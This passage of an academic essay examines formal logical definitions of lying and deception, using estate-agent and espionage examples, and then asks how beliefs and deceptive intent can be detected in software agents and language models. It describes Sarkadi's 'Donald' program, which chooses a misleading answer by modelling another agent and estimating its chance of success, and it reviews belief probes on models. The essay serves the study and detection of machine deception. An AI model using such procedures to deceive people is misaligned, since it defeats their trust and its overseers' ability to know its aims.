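2. Since he is lying, he believes ¬p.
3. He therefore believes p ∧ ¬p, which BIC forbids because it requires beliefs to be consistent.

Withholding information and half-truth have the same result. Deception by bullshitting is impossible for a simpler reason. The agent would have to both believe p and not believe it, which is a contradiction in ordinary logic, so allowing the agent to hold inconsistent beliefs would not help.

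An attempt at self-deception may still be possible. Sakama and colleagues call an agent rationally balanced if he does not intend to stop believing what he believes. A balanced agent cannot lie to himself, because that would require believing ¬p while intending to believe p instead. But rational balance is an extra assumption, and without it BIC allows an agent to lie to himself as long as he does not succeed. Even a balanced agent can bullshit to himself, since a bullshitter has no opinion about p to give up.

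*Paradoxes of Self-Deception and the Multiple Aspects of the Self-Concept* (Kanasugi, 2012) describes the traditional view of self-deception, in which someone who wants p to be true intentionally makes himself believe it, despite believing that it is false. Philosophers have found two paradoxes in this view, both with close counterparts in BIC. The self-deceiver seems to need contradictory beliefs, and his plan seems bound to fail if he is aware of it. In BIC, he is always aware of his intentions. Kanasugi reports that more and more philosophers have given up the traditional view.

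A logician who wants to allow for self-deception can assign times to beliefs, as Sakama's later causal logic does. An agent can then believe ¬p at one time and p at a later time without contradiction. Suppose someone dreads a Tuesday meeting and writes it in her diary under Thursday, expecting to forget the real day. By the following week she believes the diary and misses the meeting. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin calls this self-induced deception. It avoids the paradoxes, but many people would hesitate to call it self-deception because she never has the supposedly typical inner conflict.

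Jones, who wrote the 2001 formula with Firozabadi, drops the assumption that agents are aware of what they believe. His logic, KD, still rules out contradictory beliefs (B_a p ∧ B_a ¬p), but it allows people to be wrong about their own beliefs.

A model with three worlds shows how. The flat is unrenovated in worlds 1 and 2 and renovated in world 3. The estate agent's beliefs in world 1 point only to world 2, while those in worlds 2 and 3 point only to world 3. In world 1 he believes the flat is unrenovated, because it is unrenovated in world 2. But in world 2 he believes it is renovated, so in world 1 he believes that he believes it is renovated. In world 1, then, he has a true belief about the flat that he does not admit to himself. The model violates BIC's rules, which require his beliefs in world 1 to point to world 3 as well.

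Jones's approach preserves the conflict, but it describes a state of mind and not an act that caused it. It also drops the assumption that anyone who believes ¬p believes that he believes it. The proof that liars know they are lying used that assumption, so a designer cannot both rely on that guarantee and represent this kind of self-deception.

Philosophers who take a "deflationary" approach avoid the paradoxes of self-deception by not modelling it on deceiving someone else. Wehofsits (2023), in *The relationship between self-deception and other-deception*, finds this a convincing answer to the paradoxes, but argues that how deceiving oneself and deceiving others can support each other is still difficult to describe.

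The definitions in this section have a similar difficulty. Suppose the estate agent wants a sale so badly that he comes to believe the flat is renovated, and then tells the customer it is. He is sincere by then, so he neither lies to her nor deceives her under any of the four causal definitions. If we date his beliefs, we could treat his earlier self as the owner and his later self as the honest intermediary. He would then have deceived her indirectly if he talked himself into the belief to convince her. If he did it only to feel better about his job, he would have misled her without intending to.

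## Formalising the intention to deceive

The missing condition that p is false is easy to add. The intention condition, I_a B_b p, is already in most of the formulas, but it is harder to formalise correctly. BIC gives intention nearly the same rules as belief, even though people do not intend everything that follows from what they intend.

### What the speaker wants the hearer to believe

Maximilian, the crime boss, intends Alessandro to believe that Maximilian believes there are no informants (I_a B_b B_a p), but does not intend Alessandro to believe that there are none (¬I_a B_b p).

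A speaker can also have the second intention without the first. In a confidence trick that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Newey, Sarah wants Andrew to buy shares in Cadbury. Andrew distrusts her but trusts Charlie, who is secretly working with her. Charlie falsely tells Andrew that Kraft is about to bid for Cadbury, and adds that Sarah thinks it won't. Sarah then tells Andrew that Kraft is about to bid. She wants him to conclude that she doesn't believe what she is saying but is mistaken, and that Kraft really is about to bid. With p for "Kraft is about to bid", she intends Andrew to believe p and also to believe that she believes ¬p. Since intentions in BIC are consistent, she does not intend him to believe that she believes p.

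Definitions of lying differ in which of these intentions they require. Williams requires only the intention about the speaker's belief, so Maximilian lies and Sarah does not. Mahon accepts either intention, so both lie. Frankfurt, Simpson and Faulkner add the intention about the speaker's belief to the traditional definition, so neither Maximilian nor Sarah lies.

A definition of deceiving can avoid the choice, because people deceive others about something in particular. If Alessandro falls for the trick, p is "Maximilian believes that there are no informants" in every condition. If Andrew falls for it, p is "Kraft is about to bid".

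In Pavel's double bluff, p has to be a statement that nobody made. Pavel says he is going to Pinsk and wants Trofim to believe that he is going to Minsk. He also wants Trofim to think that Pavel himself believes this, since travellers usually know where they are going. If the trick works, he deceives Trofim about both his destination and his belief about it.

### What else the speaker intends

Two of BIC's rules for intention cause problems. Under the first, every agent intends every logical truth. Under the second, an agent who intends φ, and intends that if φ then ψ, also intends ψ. Logicians call an operator that obeys both rules normal. Together the rules close intention under logical consequence, so an agent who intends something also intends everything that logically follows from it.

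Suppose the estate agent lies that the flat is renovated (p). Let r be any other statement that he believes false, such as "Napoleon once lived here". BIC then implies that he also lies that p ∨ r, "the flat is renovated or Napoleon once lived here":

1. He communicates p. Anyone who communicates a statement communicates what it entails, so he communicates p ∨ r.
2. He believes ¬p and ¬r, so he believes that p ∨ r is false.
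3. It is a logical truth in BIC that if the customer believes p, she believes p ∨ r. He therefore intends this conditional. Since he also intends her to believe p, he intends her to believe p ∨ r.

These are the three conditions for a lie, so a lie about the renovation is also a lie about Napoleon and about anything else the estate agent disbelieves. He also intends that the flat either is or is not renovated, and that the customer believes so. Sakama and colleagues defend the rule behind this by noting that every theorem holds in all the states of affairs an agent might intend to bring about. That is true, but it makes "he intends φ" mean little more than "φ is the case if things go as he intends".

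The extra intentions don't turn a sincere speaker into a deceiver. If the estate agent believes what he wants the customer to believe, then by the possible-worlds rule he also believes everything that follows from it. The closure rule therefore adds lies only for speakers who are already lying, which matters to a designer who wants to count lies but not to one who only wants to know whether anyone lied.

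Foreseen consequences differ from logical ones. *Hyperintensional Intention* (Khaitovich and Özgün, 2025) takes its main example from Cohen and Levesque's *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). A patient goes to the dentist for a filling and believes it will hurt, but does not intend to be in pain. BIC gives the right result here because pain does not follow logically from a filling. The worlds compatible with the patient's intentions can include some where the filling is painless, even if none of those worlds is compatible with his beliefs.

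BIC also lets people intend things they believe impossible. An estate agent who is certain that the carpenter will not believe him can still intend her to believe him. Fallis, whom the encyclopedia quotes, denies that anyone can intend to do something they do not expect to succeed at. One way to rule out such intentions is to require every world compatible with an agent's intentions to be compatible with his beliefs too. But then the patient would intend the pain of the filling, because the filling hurts in every world compatible with his beliefs and so would hurt in every world compatible with his intentions.

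A weaker rule would require only that at least one world be compatible with both a person's beliefs and their intentions. Nobody could then intend what they believe is impossible, and the patient still would not intend the pain. But the rule would not solve the Napoleon problem, which arises from logic alone.

### Weaker operators and their costs

To remove the unwanted logical consequences, we need a non-normal operator. Khaitovich and Özgün review several. One kind limits an agent's intentions to statements he is aware of. This might exclude Napoleon, but the patient is aware of the pain, so awareness can't explain why he doesn't intend it. Another kind lists the permitted inferences as rules of practical reasoning. Khaitovich and Özgün object that such rules are arbitrary and could block any inference, including ones we want to keep.

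Beddor and Goldstein instead make intention depend on the agent's decision problem, which is the question he is trying to settle about what to do. They represent the problem by dividing possible worlds into groups, one for each complete answer. An agent intends something only if its subject matter belongs to the problem, so the patient who is deciding whether to have the filling need not intend the pain.

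Khaitovich and Özgün think this is still too coarse, because it treats any two basic statements that are true in exactly the same worlds as having the same subject matter. In their counterexample, the train numbered (2;13) leaves from platform 2 at 13:00, and a customer asks a station clerk for a ticket by train number. The clerk knows when and where the train leaves, and intends to hand over a ticket for train (2;13), but does not intend to hand over a ticket for a one o'clock train, because the time is irrelevant to finding the right ticket in the pile.

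Their own operator treats decision problems as basic objects and assigns to each statement φ a set s(φ) of the problems it at least partly solves. An agent intends φ when two conditions hold:

- φ is true in every world compatible with his intentions.
- The problem he is working on belongs to s(φ).

A disjunction solves a problem only if both of its parts do, so s(φ ∨ ψ) = s(φ) ∩ s(ψ). If the estate agent is deciding what to tell the customer about the renovation, a statement about Napoleon does not help solve his problem, so the derivation fails at its third step. Intentions remain consistent, and someone who intends two things still intends both together. An agent also intends the necessary consequences of his intentions, but only those that bear on his problem. Likewise, he intends "p or not p" only if p bears on it. Everyone still intends one logical truth, ⊤, a symbol for truth that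 has no subject matter.

This logic cannot yet formalise deception. It has one agent and no operator for belief, and its intention operator applies only to statements of ordinary propositional logic, so we cannot write I_a B_b p. We could use a single letter for "the customer believes that the flat is renovated", but the logic would then treat her beliefs as unrelated facts, and she could believe p and ¬p at once. Khaitovich and Özgün leave belief and further agents to future work.

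Adding belief and a second agent would raise the question of whether a speaker controls what the listener believes. Khaitovich and Özgün hold that people can intend only what they believe they control, which is why the patient does not intend the pain. What the customer believes is partly up to her, and an estate agent who lies without much hope of being believed may not think he controls it. On a strict reading of their view, he would then not intend to deceive her.

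Appealing to the decision problem could also give a deceiver too easy an excuse. Suppose the estate agent wants the customer to believe whatever is on page 4 of the brochure, and he knows that page 4 describes a renovation that never happened. He could compare himself to the clerk and say that his problem was how to get her to trust page 4, and that the renovation was never his concern. Few people would accept this, because it is hard to want someone to believe a page one knows to be false without wanting them to believe the falsehood. BIC's closure rule is too strong for the Napoleon case, but if it is weakened enough to accommodate the clerk, it may no longer count the agent as intending to deceive.

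### Foreseeing a false belief without seeking it

The philosopher Michael Bratman characterises intentions by their role in planning. Someone who intends something looks for means to it, rejects plans that would interfere with it, and checks whether he has succeeded so that he can try again if he hasn't. Cohen and Levesque turn this into a logic in which an intention is a persistent goal, which the agent keeps until he achieves it, learns that it is impossible, or no longer has a reason for it. They also use persistence to explain why agents don't intend every side effect they foresee. A dental patient may expect pain without intending it, since he won't look for another way to be hurt if the dentist offers an anaesthetic.

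The same distinction separates two speakers who use the same words with the same effect. Suppose Pavel and a namesake are both going to Pinsk, and each knows that Trofim will take "To Pinsk" to mean Minsk. Each says "To Pinsk", and Trofim concludes that the speaker is going to Minsk. Pavel says it to make Trofim believe this. His namesake would rather Trofim knew the truth, but he has been asked and will not answer with a falsehood. The formula I_a B_b p is true of Pavel and false of his namesake, so only Pavel deceives Trofim.

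We could avoid the opposite verdicts by asking what the speaker foresees instead of what he intends. Chisholm and Feehan's definition of lying is close to this, since it requires the liar to believe that the hearer is justified in taking him to be sincere. According to the encyclopedia, deception on their account is strictly foreseen and not intended. But a definition of deceiving based on foresight would wrongly count Pavel's namesake as a deceiver for telling the truth, because he foresees that Trofim will draw a false conclusion. He could avoid deceiving Trofim, on this definition, by falsely saying "To Minsk", so that Trofim would conclude that he was going to Pinsk. The encyclopedia notes that some writers call such a statement an altruistic lie, although it is not a lie on the traditional definition.

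Under a foresight condition, the estate agent who was surprised to be believed would also not count as a deceiver, because he did not foresee his success. We could fix this by accepting either intention or foresight, but Pavel's namesake would still count as a deceiver.

The case for foresight is stronger when the speaker could easily have prevented the mistake. Two estate agents each truthfully tell a customer that a flat's kitchen is new, knowing she will conclude that the whole flat has been renovated. The other rooms haven't been touched in thirty years, and either agent could have told her so in one more sentence. The first agent mentions the kitchen so that she will draw the false conclusion, while the second mentions it because she asked and doesn't mind what she concludes. She makes the same mistake with both agents and suffers the same harm, but under the intention condition only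 the first has deceived her.

An estate agent who cares only about selling a house may still intend to deceive the buyer, because people intend their means as well as their ends. If he is counting on her false belief to close the sale, that belief is part of his plan. On Bratman's account, he would then look for another way to convince her if she seemed doubtful, and he would not show her a surveyor's report that would correct her. If he would willingly show her the report, her mistake is only a side effect of his effort to sell.

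BIC cannot distinguish a mistake that is the agent's means from one that is a side effect. Let s be "she buys the flat". If her mistake is his means, he intends s and believes that s will happen only if she makes the mistake. If it is a side effect, he may also intend s and expect her to be mistaken when she buys. Both beliefs can be written in BIC as B_a(s ⊃ B_b p), and I_a B_b p does not follow in either case. The cases differ in whether her belief is a cause of the sale, and expressing that requires the causal conditional.

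Sakama and colleagues' formula for "lies with objectives" describes a speaker who lies that σ so that the hearer will believe some further statement φ. It does not require the speaker to intend that the hearer believe σ, even as a means to that end. In their example, a woman tells a telephone salesperson that she has something on the stove. She wants him to believe that she can't talk, and Sakama and colleagues say that she need not intend him to believe that she is cooking. On Bratman's account, this depends on her plan. She intends him to believe that she is cooking if her plan relies on his believing it, but not if both of them treat the remark as a polite way to end the call.

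It is therefore easier to accept the opposite verdicts than to avoid them. The indifferent agent may have done something as bad as deceiving, but his fault is failing to correct a mistake he knew he was causing. Pavel's namesake causes the same kind of mistake and has no honest way to correct it. Separating the two cases would require a condition on what a speaker could or should have done, and BIC has no operator for either.

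### The full conjunction

With the intention condition in place, we can put together the best definition that the earlier repairs allow. It follows Carson's weaker version, which requires only that the speaker not believe p, and it uses the operator with a place for the means that Firozabadi and Jones introduced:

¬p ∧ ¬B_a p ∧ I_a B_b p ∧ E_a(Δ, B_b p)

In words, p is false, a does not believe p, a intends b to believe p, and a makes b believe p by bringing about Δ. Δ can be a remark, a forged invoice, a fake rabbit or, for those who accept deception by omission, silence. The table applies the formula to the seven test cases and several others.

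| Case | p | Is p false? | Does a not believe p? | Does a intend b to believe p? | Does a's act make b believe p? | Deception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Wall | Gris is in the cemetery. | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Steffi's mistaken report | There is no talk on Friday. | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| The bridge | The bridge is safe. | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Pavel's double bluff, if it works | Pavel is going to Minsk. | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
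| Pavel's double bluff, as in the joke | Pavel is going to Minsk. | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Mary's answer, if John is fooled | Mary has not seen Valentino this week. | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The eavesdropping agents, if fooled | The pick-up is at midnight tomorrow. | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The carpenter | The parquet is of high quality. | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Steffi's talk on "Lewis" | The talk is about C. S. Lewis. | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
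| Pavel's namesake | He is going to Minsk. | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Maximilian, if Alessandro is fooled | Maximilian believes that there are no informants. | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The formula classifies all the undisputed cases correctly. Each condition is also needed, because each excludes a case that the others do not. Without ¬p, The Wall would count as deception, and without ¬B_a p, so would Steffi's mistaken report. The intention condition excludes the talk on "Lewis" and the case of Pavel's namesake, and the causal condition excludes the carpenter case.

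The formula gives Carson's verdict on the two disputed cases among the seven. Someone who prefers the traditional verdict on the bridge case can replace ¬B_a p with B_a ¬p. Someone who agrees with Chisholm and Feehan that Steffi's mistaken report deceived Paul has to drop ¬B_a p. Dropping the intention condition instead would not change the verdict, because Steffi did intend Paul to believe her.

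### The right belief by the wrong route

The formula still counts the estate agent as a deceiver. He planned to lie on Friday, but he misled the customer on Thursday only because he carelessly left another flat's invoice on his desk.

We could add that the intention must cause the act, written I_a B_b p ⇒ Δ. This excludes the case where he left the invoice out through ordinary carelessness. But suppose the thought of Friday's lie makes him so nervous that he forgets to put the invoice away. Then his intention caused the act and the act caused her belief, but he still did not leave the invoice out on purpose.

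A better repair is to require him to perform the act he intended. Fowler and colleagues use a logic called the cognitive event calculus, which does without possible worlds and treats every intention as an intention to perform an action at a particular time. Such a logic can distinguish a plan to say something on Friday from leaving an invoice on a desk on Thursday, because both the action and the time differ. Intended actions are not enough, though, because the sincere colleague also plans to say on Friday that the flat is renovated. The two agents differ only in what they believe and hope to achieve.

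The false belief can also arise in an unintended way after the speaker has acted. On Friday the estate agent says, as planned, that the flat has been renovated. Because of a passing lorry, the customer mishears him as saying that it has not. She suspects that he is lying to put her off and keep the flat for a friend, so she concludes that it has been renovated. She now has the false belief he wanted her to have, and she has it because of words he spoke to produce it. All four conditions hold, and he performed exactly the act he intended. But his lie worked only because she misheard it and took him for a liar, and many people would hesitate to say that he had deceived her.

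Requiring the deceiver to provide evidence would exclude Andrew's operation on Ben's brain but not the misheard lie, because the customer bases her belief on what she heard the agent say.

Some definitions of lying go further and describe the route that the liar has in mind. To express this, let R stand for the intended intermediate step, and replace the intention condition with:

I_a(R ⇒ B_b p) ∧ (R ⇒ B_b p)

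The speaker intends the hearer to believe p because of R, and she does. A causal conditional implies both of its parts, so by BIC's closure rule he also intends her to believe p, which makes the old condition unnecessary. Closure is useful here, though the weaker operators would allow the same step as long as her believing p is relevant to his decision problem.

The difficulty is in choosing R. Simpson holds that a liar intends the hearer to be wrong about the matter because she is wrong about what the liar believes. This suggests using B_b B_a p, "she thinks that he believes it", as R. But this is also true of the customer who misheard. She takes him to be lying when he denies that the flat is renovated, so she thinks that he believes it is, and therefore believes it herself. Simpson also requires the liar to invoke the hearer's trust, which this choice of R leaves out.

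Faulkner's account of telling works better. On this account, the speaker intends the hearer to believe p because she recognises that he intends her to believe it, so R is B_b I_a B_b p. The customer who misheard thinks the speaker intends her to believe the opposite, so R is false and the formula correctly excludes her case.

Faulkner's route suits lying, but deception has no standard route. An estate agent who plants a forged invoice, for example, needs the customer not to recognise his intention. R therefore has to vary with the deceiver's plan, so the definition has to begin "there is some R such that". BIC cannot express this because it cannot quantify over statements, though a richer logic could.

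Even in a richer logic, someone would have to decide how much of the plan to include in R. Suppose the estate agent leaves the forged invoice in the kitchen, but a cleaner moves it and the customer finds it in the hall. The agent has still deceived her, so R should not mention the kitchen. But if R is only "she sees the invoice", it is too broad. Suppose she can't read the invoice, so she telephones a friend to ask about it, and the friend, thinking of another flat, assures her that the renovation was excellent. Seeing the invoice led to her belief, but through a friend's mistake that nobody had planned.

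This problem is not specific to deception, since the same question arises about a footballer who shoots at the goal and scores off a passing dog. A logician could therefore add an operator for "a intentionally brings it about that φ" without assuming anything about deception, and formalise deception as ¬p ∧ ¬B_a p together with that operator applied to B_b p. But unless the operator comes with a rule for when it applies, anyone using the formula must judge the lorry and the friend case by case.

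## Deciding whether an agent has the required beliefs and intentions

A definition of deception can be correct even if nobody can tell when it applies. The law defines murder partly by the killer's intention, and that definition is not wrong just because nobody can prove the intention in some cases. So far we have stipulated what the estate agent believes and intends, but his customer has to work it out from what he says and does. Anyone who wants to enforce a rule against deception by people or programs has the same problem.

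### Messages defined by the sender's mind

Designers of computer agents met this problem in the 1990s, when they tried to agree on standard languages for programs from different companies. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, or FIPA, modelled its standard on the language Arcol, which required agents to assert only what they believed. The standard defines each type of message, such as "inform" or "request", by the sender's attitudes. A program that informs another that p must believe p and must not think that the other already believes it. The intended effect is that the other program comes to believe p. Agents did not have to use "inform", but any that did had to follow its definition.

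This rule requires B_a p, so a lying program breaks it, because a liar believes ¬p. The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected in 1998 that nobody could establish whether a program had broken the rule. Suppose a program tells another that it is raining. We might say that it believes this only if its memory contains the entry "raining" in a list labelled "beliefs". But most programs have no such list, and two programs with identical lists may still behave differently. If we don't require an explicit entry, anyone can claim anything about what the program believes. We then have to take the designer's word that the program complies, which is like accepting a comment in the code as proof that the code is correct.

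Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, treats compliance as a test in which a tester receives a program and has to determine whether it respects the language's definitions whenever it communicates. The tester can read the code, which an outsider usually can't. Wooldridge still thought the test impossible for FIPA's standard, because nobody understood how to attribute the beliefs and intentions it requires to programs. Wooldridge (2000), in *Semantic issues in the verification of agent communication languages*, calls a language's meaning verifiable if an independent observer could determine whether an agent conforms to it.

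To address this, he replaced belief with a kind of knowledge that depends only on a program's state, meaning the point it has reached in its code and the values in its memory. A program knows p if p is true in every state of the whole system in which the program's own state is the same. Suppose an advertising program stores a 1 for each flat listed as renovated. If the system allows a 1 only for flats that really are renovated, a program that has stored a 1 for a flat knows that the flat is renovated. A tester can check this by studying the system, without asking whether the program has a mind.

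This kind of knowledge can never be false, so it is a poor substitute for belief in a definition of deception. Suppose owners can enter the 1 themselves, and one enters it for an unrenovated flat. The program's state is now compatible with either p or ¬p, so it knows neither. If it advertises the flat as renovated, it breaks Wooldridge's rule for "inform", although it makes the same honest mistake as the estate agent whom the owner misled. A program that advertises flats at random breaks the rule for the same reason. The test can identify a program that knows a flat is unrenovated and advertises it as renovated, but it cannot distinguish an honest mistake from bullshit.

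Singh's alternative was to define messages by the public commitments they create. A seller's program might be committed to answering requests for a price, quoting the same price to every buyer within a set period, and honouring a quote if the buyer accepts in time. Other programs can check from the messages alone whether it meets these commitments, so the seller can keep its code secret. Human institutions often work the same way. Someone who makes the winning bid at an auction owes the money even if he never intended to pay.

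We could similarly say that the estate agent commits himself to the flat being renovated when he tells the customer that it is. If it isn't, he has broken his commitment, but so has his colleague who sincerely told her the same thing. Ibbieta kept his commitment even though he lied to the guards, because what he told them happened to be true. We can therefore use commitments to decide who owes the customer compensation, but not who deceived her. Singh allowed that a protocol might still require sincerity, but only if it also gave a criterion for deciding what an agent believes.

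### Programs with explicit beliefs and desires

The objection is weaker when a program reasons with beliefs and we can look inside it. Singh, Rao and Georgeff, in *Formal Methods in DAI*, distinguish two uses of a logic of agents. A designer can use it to describe an agent from outside, whether or not the agent can reason, or the agent can use it in its own reasoning, in which case the formulas are part of the program.

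In *Deception*, Sarkadi argues for studying deception with agents that have explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, because behaviour alone may not reveal a deceiver's purpose. For example, someone who likes coffee and hates tea could drink tea every day in front of a friend to make the friend think he likes it. The friend would reasonably believe this, and would only become more confident after watching him for another month.

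Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a program called Donald that deceives another called Ivan. Donald has beliefs, desires and a model of what Ivan believes. To illustrate, suppose Donald is selling a flat that it believes is unrenovated, and desires that Ivan believe it is renovated. Donald also believes that Ivan thinks any flat with a new kitchen has been renovated. When Ivan asks about the flat, Donald chooses an answer as follows:

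1. It considers answering that the kitchen is new.
2. It assumes that Ivan will believe this, and adds the belief to its model of Ivan.
3. It works out what Ivan would conclude, which is that the flat has been renovated.
4. This is what Donald wants Ivan to believe, so it estimates the chance of success and answers if the chance is high enough.

Donald estimates its chance of deceiving Ivan by multiplying its estimate of Ivan's trust, which depends on how skilled Donald is at judging trust, by its confidence in its model of Ivan. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the chance is 0.48. That is high enough for a "reckless" Donald, whose threshold is 0.25, to give the answer, but not for a "cautious" one, whose threshold is 0.75. A reckless Donald may therefore try to deceive Ivan while expecting to fail, like the estate agent who was surprised to be believed.

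An inspector who can read Donald's memory can find most of what a definition requires: Donald's belief that the flat is unrenovated, its desire about Ivan's belief, and the prediction that led it to choose its answer. But the inspector must also check that the program uses these entries. If Donald gave every buyer the same scripted answer, a list labelled "desires" would not explain why it gave that answer to Ivan.

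Donald's memory can show only that he tried to deceive Ivan. Sarkadi and colleagues count deception as successful when Ivan reaches a conclusion that Donald wanted him to reach and believes is false. Like the formulas of Sakama and colleagues, this definition still needs a further condition, ¬p, to require that the conclusion p is actually false.

### What a hearer can infer

A customer normally cannot inspect anyone's memory. *Mindreading Deception in Dialog* (Isaac and Bridewell, 2014) considers what a hearer can infer when someone contradicts what the hearer believes. In its example, Pratt tells Jones that their colleague Smith got promoted by flattering the boss. Jones believes that Smith earned the promotion and has to decide how to interpret the remark.

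Isaac and Bridewell separate two things Jones needs to know: what Pratt believes, and whether Pratt has an ulterior motive, meaning a goal he puts ahead of saying only what he believes.

| What Jones thinks Pratt believes | If Pratt has an ulterior motive | If he has none |
|---|---|---|
| Smith earned the promotion | Lying | A slip of the tongue |
| Pratt has no opinion | Bullshit | Ignorance |
| Smith did not earn it | Paltering | False belief |

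Paltering is speaking truthfully in order to deceive, and resembles the half-truth of Sakama and colleagues. In Isaac and Bridewell's example, Pratt knows that Smith earned the promotion but truthfully mentions the flattery so that Jones will think Smith didn't earn it. This example fits the table only if we classify Pratt by what he believes about the flattery, not the promotion. If Pratt says whatever he thinks Jones wants to hear, he is pandering, regardless of what he believes himself.

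Knowing what a speaker believes makes it easier to tell what he intends, and vice versa. If Jones knows that Pratt was away for the past month and has no inside information, he only needs to ask whether Pratt is bullshitting or fishing for news. The setting also helps, since bullshit is common at a water cooler but unlikely on the witness stand. A listener may not need a full answer. When a patient asks for the painkiller Vicodin, an emergency doctor may only need to know whether the patient is lying about the pain. A family doctor may also need to know why, because the patient needs treatment if he is an addict rather than a dealer.

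Isaac and Bridewell's framework represents what Jones thinks about Pratt at one moment, but doesn't specify how he should form or revise these opinions. It starts by assuming that other people share one's beliefs unless there is reason to think otherwise. Without further rules, Jones would take every disagreement for a lie or a slip. His evidence is also weak. Sarkadi (2024), in *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence*, reports a fairly strong consensus that cues such as fleeting facial expressions help people detect deception only slightly better than chance.

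Looking for ulterior motives also picks out different speakers than the usual definitions do. Suppose an estate agent believes a flat is renovated, but would have told the customer so even if he hadn't believed it. He puts the sale ahead of the truth, so his remark is deceptive under Isaac and Bridewell's scheme. By the traditional definition, he isn't attempting to deceive her, because he wants her to believe only what he believes himself.

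### Belief and intention as patterns of decision

Some programs represent their beliefs explicitly, but many people doubt that other programs have beliefs at all. Ward and colleagues therefore define belief and intention by how an agent's decisions would change in different circumstances. They use structural causal games, diagrams that show how each agent's decision depends on what it observes and affects what happens next. Each agent tries to maximise its expected score by choosing a policy, which is a rule for what to do given what it observes.

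One of their examples is a war game between a signaller and a target. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It knows which, but the target does not. The signaller retreats or defends, and the target sees this and then decides whether to attack. The target scores 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone. The signaller scores 2 if the target does not attack, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

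Suppose the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only a signaller that retreats. Neither can do better by changing its policy alone. A weak signaller scores 2 by defending but would score 1 by retreating, because the target would attack. The target learns nothing from seeing the signaller defend, so it expects 0.9 from holding back and 0.1 from attacking.

Let p be "the signaller is strong", and suppose that it is actually weak. Ward and colleagues' definitions apply as follows:

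1. An agent believes p if it acts as though it knew that p is true, and would have acted differently had it known that p is false. To test this, we imagine a second game in which the target can see whether the signaller is strong. There it would attack only a weak signaller. In the actual game it never attacks, just as if it knew that the signaller was strong. It therefore believes p, which is false.
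2. An agent intends to influence something if that was its reason for acting, so that it would have acted differently had the effect already been secured. If the target were never going to attack, a weak signaller would retreat and score 3. It defends in order to prevent an attack, so it intends the target's decision.
3. The signaller deceives the target about p if it intends to bring about the target's decision, the target falsely believes p, and the signaller does not believe p. The signaller defends whether it is strong or weak. Its behaviour does not respond to p, so it does not believe p, and all three conditions hold.

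Under the definition, two kinds of honest error that resemble Steffi's are not deception. In one example, a submarine truthfully signals the position of a minefield, but noise garbles the message. In the other, a tennis umpire with a 99% accurate view of the ball makes a wrong call that he believes.

The war game also shows how much these attitudes differ from ordinary beliefs and intentions. A strong signaller can see that it is strong, but it too would defend whether it was strong or weak, so by this test it doesn't believe that it is strong. The test can identify a belief only through decisions that depend on it. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour may not be enough to identify an agent's beliefs and intentions.

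Another difficulty is that their three conditions leave out what caused the false belief. They explain the second condition as meaning that the signaller causes this belief, but the condition only requires the target to have it. In the war game, the target would have left the signaller alone even without seeing it defend, because most signallers are strong. The signaller at most keeps the target from finding out the truth.

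This brings back the coincidence problem. Suppose a friend has convinced the customer that the flat is renovated, and the estate agent, who knows that it isn't, gets her to buy it by lowering the price. He intends her decision to buy, her false belief affects that decision, and he does not share the belief. All three conditions hold, even though he told her nothing about the renovation and did not cause her belief. The definition needs a causal condition, which the game diagrams are well suited to expressing.

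### Belief and desire as functions

Thormann, in work still in progress, wants a definition that looks inside the system, partly because skilled deception may be indistinguishable from honesty in behaviour. He replaces belief and desire with what he calls g-beliefs and g-desires, short for "generalized". These are states of a system that meet two conditions:

1. The g-belief that p and the g-desire that q together have the function of causing behaviour that tends to bring about q if p is the case.
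2. The two states can vary separately. Combining the same g-desire with a different g-belief, or the same g-belief with a different g-desire, can produce states whose function is to cause different behaviour.

"Function" here means what a state is for, as a result of design, training or natural selection. A state can fail to perform its function, so g-beliefs can be false. A definition of deception has to allow for false beliefs.

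A thermostat is the simplest system that qualifies. If it measures 17 degrees and is set to 20, it g-believes that the temperature is 17, g-desires that it be 20, and turns the heating on. If it measured 22 instead, or were set to 15, it would turn the heating off. A table fails the second condition. Its legs have the function of keeping it stable, but it has no separate states that could combine to make it do something else. An animal's alarm call also fails if it always triggers the same flight, because the information about the predator and the impulse to flee cannot be separated.

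A thermostat's g-attitudes concern only temperatures, and Thormann does not claim that it has a mind. He chose such undemanding conditions so that people who disagree about whether machines have beliefs might still agree about g-beliefs. With a as the system and b as its victim, a strategically deceives b when three conditions hold:

1. Its behaviour causes b to g-believe a false statement p, or prevents b from coming to g-believe ¬p.
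2. It g-believes ¬p.
3. Its behaviour results from its g-attitudes in the way they function to cause behaviour. It g-desires that b g-believe p, and g-believes that the behaviour will make b do so.

If b is human, we can replace "g-believe" with "believe" wherever b is the believer. A thermostat cannot strategically deceive anyone, because it has no g-beliefs about what others believe. A program trained to play a bluffing game could strategically deceive its opponent if it had developed states that track how each move affects the opponent's beliefs and that guide its choice of moves. It might be able to deceive only about that game.

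The third condition excludes the estate agent who left another flat's invoice on his desk. He wanted the customer to have the false belief, but he left the invoice out through carelessness, not because he thought it would convince her. The condition doesn't exclude the case where a lorry made the customer mishear the agent's lie, since he spoke for the reason the condition requires. Thormann's definition has the same drawback as Meggle's formula. An estate agent who does not expect to be believed, but is, fails the third condition, and Michael, who had no opinion about the bridge, fails the second.

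### Evidence from language models

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. To make each prediction, it computes many layers of numbers called activations. Under Thormann's definition, a model can strategically deceive only if some of these activations are g-beliefs and g-desires. He reviewed selected studies and found candidates for both, but not yet the combination that deception requires.

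To look for beliefs, researchers give a model true and false statements, record its activations, and train a second program, called a probe, to predict from the activations which statements were true. Several probes have done this accurately. But the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies truth in the model's training text, such as social acceptability. They would call a pattern of activations a belief only if it is accurate, coherent, and similar across topics, and the model uses it to produce its answers.

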